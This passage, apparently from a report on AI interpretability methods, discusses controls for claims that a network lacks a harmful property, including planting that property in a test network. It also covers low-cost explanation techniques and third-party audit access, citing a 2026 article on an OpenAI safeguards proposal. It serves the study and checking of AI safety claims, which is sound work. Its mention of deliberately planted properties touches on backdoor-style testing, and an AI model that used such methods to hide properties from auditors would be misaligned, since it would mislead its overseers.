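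The entry on the family matters most when a report claims that a harmful property is absent, because readers can use the entry to check that some surrogate in the family could have shown that property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain unresolved.

If the claim is that a network lacks a property, the control should be a network with that property planted in it, and the direct tests should concentrate on the groups where a failure would do the most harm.

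None of this needs to take much computation. According to the same paper, explanations can be fitted after training without retraining the network, analysts can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored, and several kinds of control need at most one run of the network. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses. A developer could therefore publish a finding like the one about the lenient grader as a hypothesis, without a full set of controls, as long as no release decision depends on it.

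Outsiders also need a way to check the figures. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in December 2026 that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. It suggested basing these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's own perplexity figures come from its internal code, so third parties cannot verify them. They could not verify fidelity figures either if only the developer could query the network. An auditor with query access could label new inputs, recompute the range and look for a surrogate for which the claim is false.
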